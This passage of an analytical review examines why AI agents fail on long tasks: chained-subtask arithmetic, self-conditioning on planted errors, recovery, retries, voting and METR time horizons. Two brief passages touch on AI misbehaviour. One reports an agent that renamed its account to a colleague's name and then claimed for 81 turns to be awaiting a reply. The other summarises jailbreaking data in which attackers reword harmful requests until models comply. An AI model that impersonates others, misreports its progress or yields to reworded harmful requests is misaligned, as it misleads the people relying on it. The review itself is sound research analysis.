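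The exponents have little support. Khanal and colleagues sorted tasks by estimated human time, and each group contains different tasks. A long task takes a person at least six times as long as a short one, so an exponent based on human time would be at least six, and the predicted success rate would be even lower. The ratio in tool calls depends on the kind of work. In their programming examples, a short task takes an agent 4 to 6 steps and a long one 15 to 25, which fits an exponent of about four. Documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process may need only four to eight tool calls, hardly more than a short document task. Nobody measured the parts of the long tasks separately, so the study can't confirm or refute the product rule.

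Their explanation also has the effect of correlation backwards. They argue in an appendix that positively correlated errors make a fully correct attempt less likely than the product rule predicts. Correlation does make the number of errors vary more from one attempt to the next, as they observe. But if the average number of errors stays the same and some attempts have more of them, more attempts can have none. For two subtasks, the formula above shows that positive correlation makes a fully correct attempt more likely. An agent that persists in a mistake, as Khanal and colleagues describe, adds errors to an attempt that has already failed, which doesn't lower its success rate.

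*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that because agents rarely undo early errors, long runs stay free of errors less often than a constant hazard rate would predict. But a constant-hazard model already assumes that agents never recover, so poor recovery can't push success below its prediction. Success falls below it only if agents become more likely to make a first error as the task goes on.

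### Chains that fall short

In some tests, agents become less reliable when problems are chained. *R-HORIZON* (2025) measured this with mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to grade both alone and together. It links the problems by replacing a number in each with a quantity calculated from the previous answer. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem contained the number 20, the second problem now uses "the first answer plus 8". The model has to solve all the problems in one response, and a single wrong answer fails the chain. The predicted success rate for the chain is the product of the success rates on the original problems, as a fair test requires.

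*R-HORIZON* found that success fell across 25 models as chains of problems grew longer. Where it compares a model's results with the product of its single-problem success rates, the results were lower. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from a 2025 mathematics contest but only 24.6% of five-problem chains, compared with the roughly 51% that its average rate predicts. The shortfall varied with the problems. Qwen3-235B solved 69% of chains from the 2024 edition of the same contest, close to the predicted 72% or so, but only 29% from the 2025 edition, where the prediction was about 67% (predictions are own arithmetic from average rates).

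Relatively few of the errors came from passing a number from one problem to the next. As chains grew, models made more mistakes within individual problems and often stopped before answering every problem. They also spent more of their reasoning on the early problems than on the later ones.

Training changed the result a great deal. *R-HORIZON* took a small model, R1-Qwen-7B, and trained copies of it on single problems or on chains. The table shows how they did on chains of eight problems from another set (predictions are own arithmetic from average rates):

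| Further training | Single problems | Eight-problem chains, predicted | Eight-problem chains, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems raised the predicted success rate on chains but slightly lowered the actual rate. Training on chains of four barely changed single-problem accuracy but more than quadrupled success on chains of eight. A model's standalone rates are therefore a poor guide to its success on a chain unless we also know how well it works through several problems in a row. These models solved the problems in one long text, so the figures may not apply to agents that use tools and save their results in files.

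*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss among coding agents asked to build the software for an experiment on fruit flies. In seven stages, the software tracks each fly on video, puts the tracks into common coordinates, locates 21 points on each body, calculates features of the behaviour, detects walking, divides the leg movements into phases, and tests whether activating certain neurons changed the gait. The team compared the agents' work at each stage with ground-truth labels or a scientist's own solution, and ran each agent three times per task.

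Agents solved several stages reliably when they worked on one at a time. When two of the agents had to build the whole pipeline, neither produced a correct final analysis in any of three attempts, even with full instructions for every stage. This is consistent with the product rule, because no agent ever passed the fly-tracking stage, even in isolation, so the product of the stage rates was zero.

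The stages graded independently of earlier results are more informative. Claude Code and Codex, the two agents that built the whole pipeline, both located body points well when that was their only task. In the pipeline, Claude Code passed this stage once in three attempts and Codex never did. Both agents also did worse at detecting walking in the pipeline than on its own. Faulty inputs can't explain these drops, because Horstmann and colleagues tested these stages separately on new data.

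The agents seem to have worked less carefully on each part. Nearly half of the model files they submitted for these two stages broke the required format, an error that didn't occur when each stage was a separate task. Claude Code trained its networks for fewer rounds, and Codex left out a standard technique for varying the training data, though it had used that technique every time it worked on the stage alone.

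The final statistical stage did depend on earlier results, so the team tried giving it correct ones. With correct fly tracks alone, the stage still failed in all three attempts by each agent. With correct results from every earlier stage, it passed in two of three attempts for Claude Code and one of three for Codex. Codex's scores were then about as good as when it had worked on the statistics alone, which suggests that its only problem was bad inputs. Claude Code's scores were still slightly lower than when it had worked on the statistics alone, so its statistical code had probably become worse as well. These results hint at causes, but the success rates are very uncertain because the test covered a single pipeline with three attempts per agent.

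### When damaged inputs lower success

The exact rule for a chain holds with or without independence:

end-to-end success rate = (rate at step 1) × (rate at step 2 after step 1 succeeded) × (rate at step 3 after steps 1 and 2 succeeded) × …

An agent completes a chain of steps more often than the product of their standalone success rates predicts if, taken together, later steps go better after earlier successes than they do alone, and less often if they go worse. In the 100 months of accounts, the agent got the first subtask right in 90 months and both right in 85. It therefore got the second right 94% of the time when it had got the first right, compared with 90% overall.

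Damaged inputs don't always lower the end-to-end success rate. Suppose an agent gets each of two subtasks right 90% of the time when tested on them separately, but always fails the second if it got the first wrong. In 100 attempts, it gets the first right 90 times and both right 81 times, as the product rule predicts. Its success rate on the second subtask drops from 90% to 81%, but the extra failures all occur in attempts that had already failed on the first subtask.

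The end-to-end rate does fall below the product if the first result passes its check but makes a later subtask harder. For example, the agent might copy every amount correctly but abbreviate the suppliers' names inconsistently. A grader that checks only amounts and dates would pass the spreadsheet, but the inconsistent names might lower the agent's success rate at matching invoices from 90% to 70%. The agent would then complete both subtasks in 63 of 100 attempts, instead of the 81 predicted by the product of the standalone rates. In a job of 20 subtasks, if working from its own results instead of clean ones lowered the agent's success rate on each of the last 19 from 96% to 93%, its end-to-end rate would drop from 44% to 24% (own arithmetic). A long, crowded context could lower the rates in the same way even if the inputs had no flaws.

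The product rule's prediction therefore depends on where an analyst measures the step rates. In the first of these two cases, multiplying the rates observed inside the chain (90% and 81%) would predict 73%, so the agent, which completes 81% of chains, would seem to beat the rule. The results of Siu and colleagues may contain some of this effect. If their chains were split equally among the three lengths, GPT-5.5's in-chain rate of 49% would predict that it completes about 14% of them, and it completed 15%. When the tasks arrived one at a time, the prediction would be 27% and the result was 31% (own arithmetic). Neither comparison measures how much the chain lowered the task rates.

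Both effects can operate in the same job. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study that divides a tax decision into five subtasks, notes that results can exceed the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and fall below it when errors are spread out or arise as one agent hands work to another. So a match with the prediction doesn't prove that the subtasks succeed or fail independently. Wan and colleagues found almost perfect agreement on chains of two subtasks because large deviations above and below the prediction in individual worlds cancelled out in the average.

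## What happens after an error, and what do checks and retries change?

The product rule treats the first error as the end of an attempt, but a real agent keeps working. It may repair the error, or build on it without noticing. Its errors can also make further errors more likely. Several language models became less accurate when researchers planted mistakes in their earlier answers, although one family of models trained to reason before answering was unaffected. Checks, retries and votes can greatly raise end-to-end success when steps are small and easy to check. One system used votes to complete more than a million steps without an error.

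### Errors planted in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues, whose formula relates step accuracy to task length, also measured how step accuracy changes during a task. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The model was given all the facts and the plan, so it only had to carry out the steps. A step counted as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so a single slip didn't make every later step count as an error.

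The team first ran open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of its runs would have had no errors after 15 turns (own arithmetic).

Accuracy on individual steps fell as the runs went on, and the two plausible causes were the growing length of the context and the build-up of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with prepared ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length explains part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history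 rose. Neither length nor position can explain this further drop, since the turn was the same in every version. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors probably continues with another error.

Larger models lost less accuracy over long tasks, but they were no better at handling errors in the history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of planted errors in it rose.

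The Qwen3 "thinking" models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that the training favored correct results over probable continuations. Deleting the models' reasoning from earlier turns, as the software does, may also help. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues ran the planted-error test on only one family of thinking models, so other families might behave differently.

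They also tried two remedies. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only if the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Rechecking barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, partly because they made arithmetic errors while doing it.

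Self-conditioning can't reduce the share of runs that are entirely correct, because it begins only after the first error. Suppose an agent gets 98% of steps right until its first error and 80% afterwards. It completes 20 steps without an error 67% of the time, the same as if errors had no effect on later steps. But its average accuracy at step 20 is 92%, so a plot of accuracy against step number shows a decline even though the hazard rate stays at 2% (own arithmetic). Self-conditioning matters in tasks that tolerate a few errors or require the agent to repair its own mistakes.

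Nobody appears to have repeated the planted-error experiment on the models of 2026. In related work, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. The likelihood roughly doubles if the error message includes the text of the failed call, as Python's messages do by default, and rises about 28-fold if the call has failed twice instead of once (both converted here from logarithmic units). These ratios don't show how often agents repeated a call, because the initial likelihood may have been tiny.

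Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one run, an agent searching a web shop kept rephrasing its query and paging through irrelevant results. Such cases are harder to interpret than planted errors, because an agent may also repeat itself when it doesn't know what else to try.

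### Accuracy that falls during a run

Accuracy also declined in a larger set of runs without planted errors. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, such as keeping account balances up to date or following a hidden chain of links with a tool. Across long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises as a run goes on.

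The figures don't establish that, because they include steps taken after the first error. Mittal doesn't make clear whether a step that starts from a wrong balance can still count as correct. If it can't, one early error makes every later step wrong. Suppose an agent misunderstands the instructions in 37.5% of its 30-step runs and gets every step of those runs wrong. In the other runs, it has a 1.4% chance at each step of making an error that makes that step and all later ones wrong. Its average accuracy would be 58% over the first ten steps and 44% over the last ten, the same as Mittal's figures, but its hazard rate would fall from 38% at the first step to 1.4% at every later one (own arithmetic).

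Success on whole tasks is a better guide to the hazard rate, since it depends only on whether a first error occurs. Mittal's results on this are mixed. A constant reliability per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the hidden chain, however, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links but only 13% with 16, where a constant hazard rate would give 76%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where a constant rate would give 45%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 links (33%) than with four (7%). All the published rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 15 runs. Mittal's projections to other benchmarks are also unreliable. Mittal reports a success rate of 42% on an eight-step task with an average step reliability of 61%, which should give 2%.

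Later steps may also be inherently harder. In the accounts job, the agent logs in at the beginning and explains the largest change near the end. If it gets 99% of the first ten subtasks right and 90% of the last ten when each is tested separately, its accuracy will fall during the job even if no subtask affects another. Errors also make some tasks longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. In the last part of a very long run, the agent is therefore often stuck on something difficult.

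Differences in difficulty can also create a false impression that one failure causes the next. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming tasks, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Suppose 85% of edits are easy and succeed on 98% of attempts, while the rest are hard and succeed on 50%. The average success rate would be 91%, but retries after a failure would succeed only 59% of the time, simply because most failures happen on hard edits (own arithmetic).

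Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing runs of the same task by the same model, as Lee did in *Capable but Unreliable* (2026). According to Wang and colleagues, Lee found that a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path if the previous call had. This supports the idea that one error makes another more likely, though a departure from the usual path isn't always an error.

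The evidence on shortening the context also conflicts. Hiding older turns helped in the running sum, but shortening the history hurt performance in Mittal's tasks. With the shortened history, the odds of success fell by about half with each doubling of task length, compared with about a third when the model saw everything (own conversion). Mittal infers that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. But cutting the history removes useful information as well as old mistakes, so the result may only show that these tasks needed the information Mittal cut.

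### What recovery is worth

Whether an early error ruins a task depends on how often the agent repairs it in time. Wang and colleagues describe this with three states. An attempt can be sound, damaged but recoverable, or failed for good. At each step:

- a sound attempt becomes damaged with probability q;
- a damaged attempt becomes sound again with probability r, the recovery rate;
- a damaged attempt fails for good with probability b.

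In the accounts job, a wrong amount in the spreadsheet is damage. It becomes a permanent failure when the agent sends the report to the finance director.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with q = 3% and b = 5% over 100 steps. The table keeps those values and varies only the recovery rate (own arithmetic from their formula):

| Recovery rate per step | Ends sound | Ends damaged | Has failed |
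|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 5% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 10% | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| 50% | 73% | 4% | 23% |

The agent makes errors equally often in every row, but the share of errors that prove fatal changes. A damaged attempt either recovers or fails, and the share that fail is b/(b + r). With no recovery, every error is eventually fatal. With a recovery rate of 25%, only 5/30, or one in six, are fatal, which has about the same effect as cutting the error rate from 3% to 0.5%. By the length formula, the agent could then handle tasks about six times as long at the same success rate.

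Unlike Miranda's two-state model, where the chance of being on track settles at a fixed level, this model has a state that an attempt can never leave. The chance of success therefore still falls towards zero as tasks get longer. Even with a 25% recovery rate, only about 1% of attempts would be on track after 1,000 steps (own arithmetic).

The parameters are invented, and real recovery rates are hard to find. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the damage. Typically, the system changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

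The sample contained only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents repair an error and go on to succeed. A language model also did the annotation. In the 88 runs where people had already labelled the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of their label 59% of the time, but the team had no measure of how far people would agree with the rest of its annotation. To measure recovery directly, researchers have to start agents from a faulty state and count the repairs. The benchmark CUA-Recovery (2026) does this with 2,250 faulty states of a computer desktop, and Wang and colleagues report that agents recognised the error in at most 44% of cases.

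Damage from an error can persist. In one run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### Restarting a task and retrying a step

An agent can try again when a check finds an error, and it repeats much less work if checks follow every step than if a single check comes at the end. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each right 95% of the time. It completes the task without an error in 36% of attempts. If a check at the end shows only that something is wrong, the agent has to start again, and it needs on average 1/0.36, or 2.8, attempts, which is about 56 steps. If a check follows every step and the agent repeats only the step that failed, each step takes an average of 1/0.95 tries and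 the whole task takes about 21 steps.

The table adds a longer task, and an agent that checks every step but has to start again from the beginning after an error (own arithmetic):

| When the check finds an error | Average steps for a 20-step task | Average steps for a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| At the end, and the agent restarts the task | 56 | 16,900 |
| At once, and the agent restarts the task | 36 | 3,400 |
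| At once, and the agent repeats that step | 21 | 105 |

The work grows exponentially with the length of the task if every error means starting over, but only in proportion to the length if the failed step can be retried on its own. The table leaves out the work of checking, and it assumes that checks catch every error, that each try is independent of the last, and that a failed try does no harm.

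According to Wang and colleagues, Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools that agents used. The agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong results that looked plausible. Suppose a check catches errors at these rates and never rejects a correct step. The agent in the example would then complete 91% of its 20-step tasks correctly if its errors were obvious, and 65% if they looked plausible (own arithmetic). Both rates are far above the 36% without checks, but 65% is still too low to trust the accounts without reviewing them.

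Retries also help less when an agent keeps failing in the same way. If it gets the decision about the contracts wrong because it misunderstands a clause, it will probably misunderstand the clause again. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that this is common, since an agent's attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed. Leaving the failed attempt in the context may make the agent even more likely to repeat the mistake, which is a reason to retry from a clean copy. But a clean copy doesn't help if it contains the original mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to the state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

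Some actions are unsafe to repeat. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, it can't tell whether the payment went through. Wang and colleagues report that in UndoBench (2026), simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Programmers guard against this by attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiving service can recognise a repeat. In another benchmark, LIMBO, such keys reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

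### Voting

When no check exists, several attempts can stand in for one. The system runs the same step three times and keeps the answer that at least two attempts agree on. If each attempt is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three attempts are:

error after voting = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

If each call has a 5% chance of error, a majority vote of three independent calls reduces the step error to 0.7%. On a 20-step task, this raises end-to-end success from 36% to 86% but takes 60 calls instead of 20. With five votes per step, the step error falls to 0.12% and end-to-end success rises to 98% (own arithmetic). *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for any number of votes. Its authors work at Lyzr, which builds agent software for businesses.

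Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency. If an attempt succeeds only 40% of the time, the chance that at least two of three succeed is 35%, so voting makes the step less reliable. Patel and colleagues therefore require an error rate below 50% per step. That condition is stricter than necessary if wrong answers differ from one another. A correct answer that appears in 40% of attempts can still win a vote over many attempts if no single wrong answer is as common.

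The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the model always gives the same wrong answer on 2% of steps and errs by chance about 3% of the time on the rest, which still makes about 5% overall. Three votes then reduce the error rate only to 2.3%, and the success rate on 20 steps is 63%, compared with 86% if errors were independent (own arithmetic). More votes can't bring the error rate below 2%. On the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved Gemma3 12B only marginally, much less than using the same amount of text for written reasoning. Shared errors may be the reason, since all the votes came from one model given the same history.

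### A million steps without an error

Voting worked far better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models reliably solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

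Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. Each prompt left out the rest of the history, so the context didn't grow and the model had no record of past errors to imitate. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed steady as the number of disks grew.

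For each move, the system collected answers until one of them led every other by three votes. If an answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the chance that the right one wins with a required lead of k votes is:

success at a step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle (own arithmetic):

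| Required lead | If 99% of answers are right | If 99.9% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | practically 100% |

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides the error rate at each step by roughly 100 or 1,000, while doubling the length of the task only doubles the number of chances to fail. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and even a million steps need only a few votes each.

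The formula assumes that errors are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues tried to make them less correlated. They discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, because both were signs of confusion. About 10% of very long answers were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Rejecting badly formatted answers instead of repairing them also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

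Errors on repeated attempts at the same step were still somewhat correlated. In a preliminary test, the model answered the same 10,000 sampled steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. That would be practically impossible if every answer had the same one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, so a few positions must have been much harder for the model than the rest.

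### Tasks that don't split into small steps

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The position after each move fits in a few lines, and two answers agree only if they are identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and they chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan without error. They assume that somebody has already divided the task into steps, and they see dividing a task into good steps automatically as an open problem. They also assume that at each step the correct answer is likely to appear and no wrong answer is more common.

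Large steps weaken the method because their answers rarely match exactly. In the formula of Meyerson and colleagues, each additional step that a call handles multiplies the cost by 1/p. If p is 95%, the task costs about 2.6 times as much with calls that handle 20 steps each as with calls that handle one, and about 160 times as much with calls that handle 100 (own arithmetic). A looser test of agreement, such as a second model that judges whether two answers mean the same, would avoid some of this cost but could also make mistakes.

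Parts of the accounts job meet the conditions. The agent can read each of the 40 invoices several times, compare the amounts digit by digit, and keep the amount that wins the vote. Converting currencies and matching payments are just as easy to divide up. Explaining the largest change does not meet the conditions, because two good explanations may have hardly a sentence in common.

The decision about the contracts is short enough to vote on, but how much voting helps depends on why the agent gets it wrong. If the agent is right 62% of the time and its errors are random, requiring a three-vote lead raises the rate to 81% (own arithmetic). If it misreads the same clause every time, every vote will be for the same wrong answer.

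The experiment did not test for errors in the plan, because the prompt supplied a correct strategy. If an agent leaves tax out of its plan, voting on each step only ensures that it carries out the wrong plan accurately. Such errors seem to be common in less tidy work. Wang and colleagues traced more than half of their failed runs to faults in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, though we can't tell from that sample how often such faults occur across all runs.

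The end-to-end success rate can therefore stay well below the rate that voting achieves on the steps it suits best. Suppose the agent makes the right decision about the contracts 62% of the time and gets each of the other 19 subtasks right 95% of the time. If failures are independent, it closes the accounts correctly in 23% of attempts. If voting raises 15 of the subtasks to 99.9% and leaves the decision and the other four subtasks unchanged, the rate rises to 50%. Raising those 15 to 100% would add less than one percentage point (own arithmetic).

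## How is difficulty spread across tasks and subtasks?

Difficulty varies greatly between tasks and between the steps of a single task. An agent may complete some tasks every time and others never, and a few hard steps often account for most of its failures. The spread of difficulty among the hardest tasks is much less certain, because agents succeed at them too rarely for anyone to measure how hard they are.

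Researchers have to infer a task's difficulty from how often a given system succeeds at it. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoLab and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports such results for a robot-control system on 100 simulated household tasks. The system attempted each task ten times and succeeded in 454 of the 1,000 runs. It completed 11 tasks every time, including cooking hot dogs and installing a modem, and never completed 12 others, including making a pizza. Results on the remaining 77 were mixed. If every task had the same 45.4% chance of success, we would expect fewer than one of the 100 to show ten successes or none (own arithmetic).

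The same study also gave partial credit, measured as the average share of goal conditions that the robot met on each task. Eight tasks scored below 0.2. Storing food scored 0.84, but the robot finished that task only once in ten runs. Packing gift baskets scored 0.65 with no complete success. A task can therefore have a low success rate either because the system can't do the activity at all or because it nearly always leaves something undone.

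These success rates are probably somewhat inflated. The developers chose the control model separately for each task, and the system succeeded only 32% of the time on a hidden test set, though with a smaller coordinating model. Each of the ten runs used a different instance of the task, so a 50% success rate might reflect five easy instances and five hard ones.

### Success rates are not difficulties

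The same set of tasks produces very different success rates for different agents. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Suppose that the difficulties of a large set of tasks follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The table shows how agents of different ability would fare (own arithmetic):

| Agent's ability | Tasks with success below 10% | Tasks between 10% and 90% | Tasks with success above 90% |
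|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| 0 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 4 | 6% | 27% | 67% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 7% | 93% |

The tasks are the same in every row. For the agent with an ability of 0, success rates pile up near 0% and 100%, even though the difficulties have a single peak in the middle. This happens whenever the standard deviation of the difficulties exceeds about 1.4 units (own calculation), because most tasks then lie well above or well below the agent's ability. Two clusters of success rates therefore don't prove that there are two kinds of task.

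Real agents show the same shift as they improve. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, gave 24 models 58 Chinese-language tasks in which an agent books rides for a simulated passenger. Each model attempted each task three times. The table sorts the models into four groups of six by success rate (the last two columns are own arithmetic):

| Group of models | Average success | Solved in all three attempts | Solved in one or two | Never solved |
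|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest six | 83% | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| Next six | 76% | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Next six | 53% | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| Weakest six | 16% | 6% | 21% | 73% |

As models improve, tasks leave the last column, and many go through a stage of mixed results before models solve them every time. *APIFlow-Bench* has a similar pattern. Of the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested, the least consistent had mixed results on at least 43% of the tasks, and the most consistent on at most about 6% (own arithmetic from the published ranges).

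Averaging over models doesn't remove the problem, because a task's average success rate still depends on which models are tested. Across all 24 models, average success on individual *RideWay* tasks ranged from 12.5% to 87.5%. The upper figure is a poor measure of how easy the easiest tasks are, since four of the models failed at nearly everything and pulled down every average. One model completed the task with the 12.5% average in all three attempts.

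### Repeated attempts and near-impossible problems

To study the hardest problems, researchers have to measure success rates close to zero, which takes many attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. A problem with a 10% success rate has a 0.003% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts, while one with a 0.1% success rate has a 90% chance (own arithmetic).

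The average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly with repeated attempts than the failure rate on a single problem. In several earlier experiments, the average followed a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained that exponential declines on individual problems can average out to a power law because a small share of problems have tiny success rates.

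Their theorem concerns the density f(p), which describes how many problems have a single-attempt success rate near p. Suppose that for very small p the density behaves like this, with C and b as positive constants:

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1)

Then, for large k, the average failure rate after k attempts is:

average failure rate ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The gamma function Γ(b) is a constant here. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild technical conditions, if average failure follows a power law with exponent b, the density of success rates must have this shape near zero. With a smaller b, more problems are nearly impossible and average failure falls more slowly.

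The reason is that after k attempts, most problems that remain unsolved have success rates below roughly 1/k. The average failure rate therefore follows the share of problems below that moving limit. The table compares two sets of problems on which a model succeeds one time in three on average. In the first, every problem has a success rate of one third. In the second, the density is 0.5 × p^(−0.5), so b is 0.5 and a tenth of the problems have success rates below 1% (own arithmetic):

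| Attempts per problem | Average failure if all problems are equally hard | Average failure if success rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 9% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 3% |

A single-attempt test could not tell these two sets apart, since both give an average score of 33%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets that other researchers had collected. In one, Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, attempted 128 problems from the MATH collection of competition mathematics. The other covered *jailbreaking*, in which an attacker rewords a harmful request until a model complies, and included 159 requests to models such as Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. In both datasets, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem or request, while the average failure rate followed a power law for nearly every model. As the theory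 predicted, the distributions of success rates had an excess near zero.

Llama 3 8B was the exception because attackers eventually got it to comply with every request within their budget of attempts. It had no group of nearly impossible requests, so the attackers' average failure rate fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. Whether difficulty has a heavy tail therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems.

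The mathematics applies to any system whose attempts are independent, but the data come from weak models and short problems. In most of the measured distributions, the highest success rate was a value such as 1% or 10%, so even the easiest problems were hard for these models. The distributions give little indication of which tasks would still have success rates near zero for an agent that already completes most of its tasks.

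### Tasks that take people equally long

A LessWrong post of February 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, dropped METR's assumption that tasks of the same length are equally hard. It fitted a Bayesian model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, plus random variation specific to that task. In the fitted model, a sizable share of tasks were as hard for AI as average tasks 22 times as long.

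Because of this spread, an "80% time horizon" can mean two things. The *typical* horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

An invented example shows why they differ. Suppose that an agent's success on average tasks follows METR's curve, with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 2. At every length, a third of tasks are average. Another third are as easy as average tasks a tenth as long, and the rest are as hard as average tasks ten times as long. The agent would have these success rates (own arithmetic):

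| Human time | Easy third | Average third | Hard third | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | nearly 100% | 99% | 42% | 80% |
| 1 hour | nearly 100% | 80% | 4% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 99% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

The typical 80% horizon is one hour, but the marginal one is 14 minutes. Easy tasks can't raise the average success rate much, because success can't exceed 100%, while hard tasks lower it a lot. At 50% the two effects cancel, so the two horizons are equal.

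According to the post, METR's published 80% horizons were too long by about a factor of ten because METR computed something close to the typical horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while the post's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method comes closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, so hard and easy tasks of the same length both affect the result. For one recent model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes in the re-analysis. The author conceded that METR doesn't compute the typical horizon but still doubted that its figure was the marginal one, since METR never explicitly averages over the spread in difficulty.

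The invented example supports METR's reply. A single curve with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of about 0.65 passes through all three figures in the last column, so an analyst could find the marginal 80% horizon without knowing that the three kinds of task exist. The curve fits very short tasks less well, giving 93% at two minutes when the true average is 99% (own arithmetic). How well METR's method recovers the marginal horizon therefore depends on whether its curve has the right shape.

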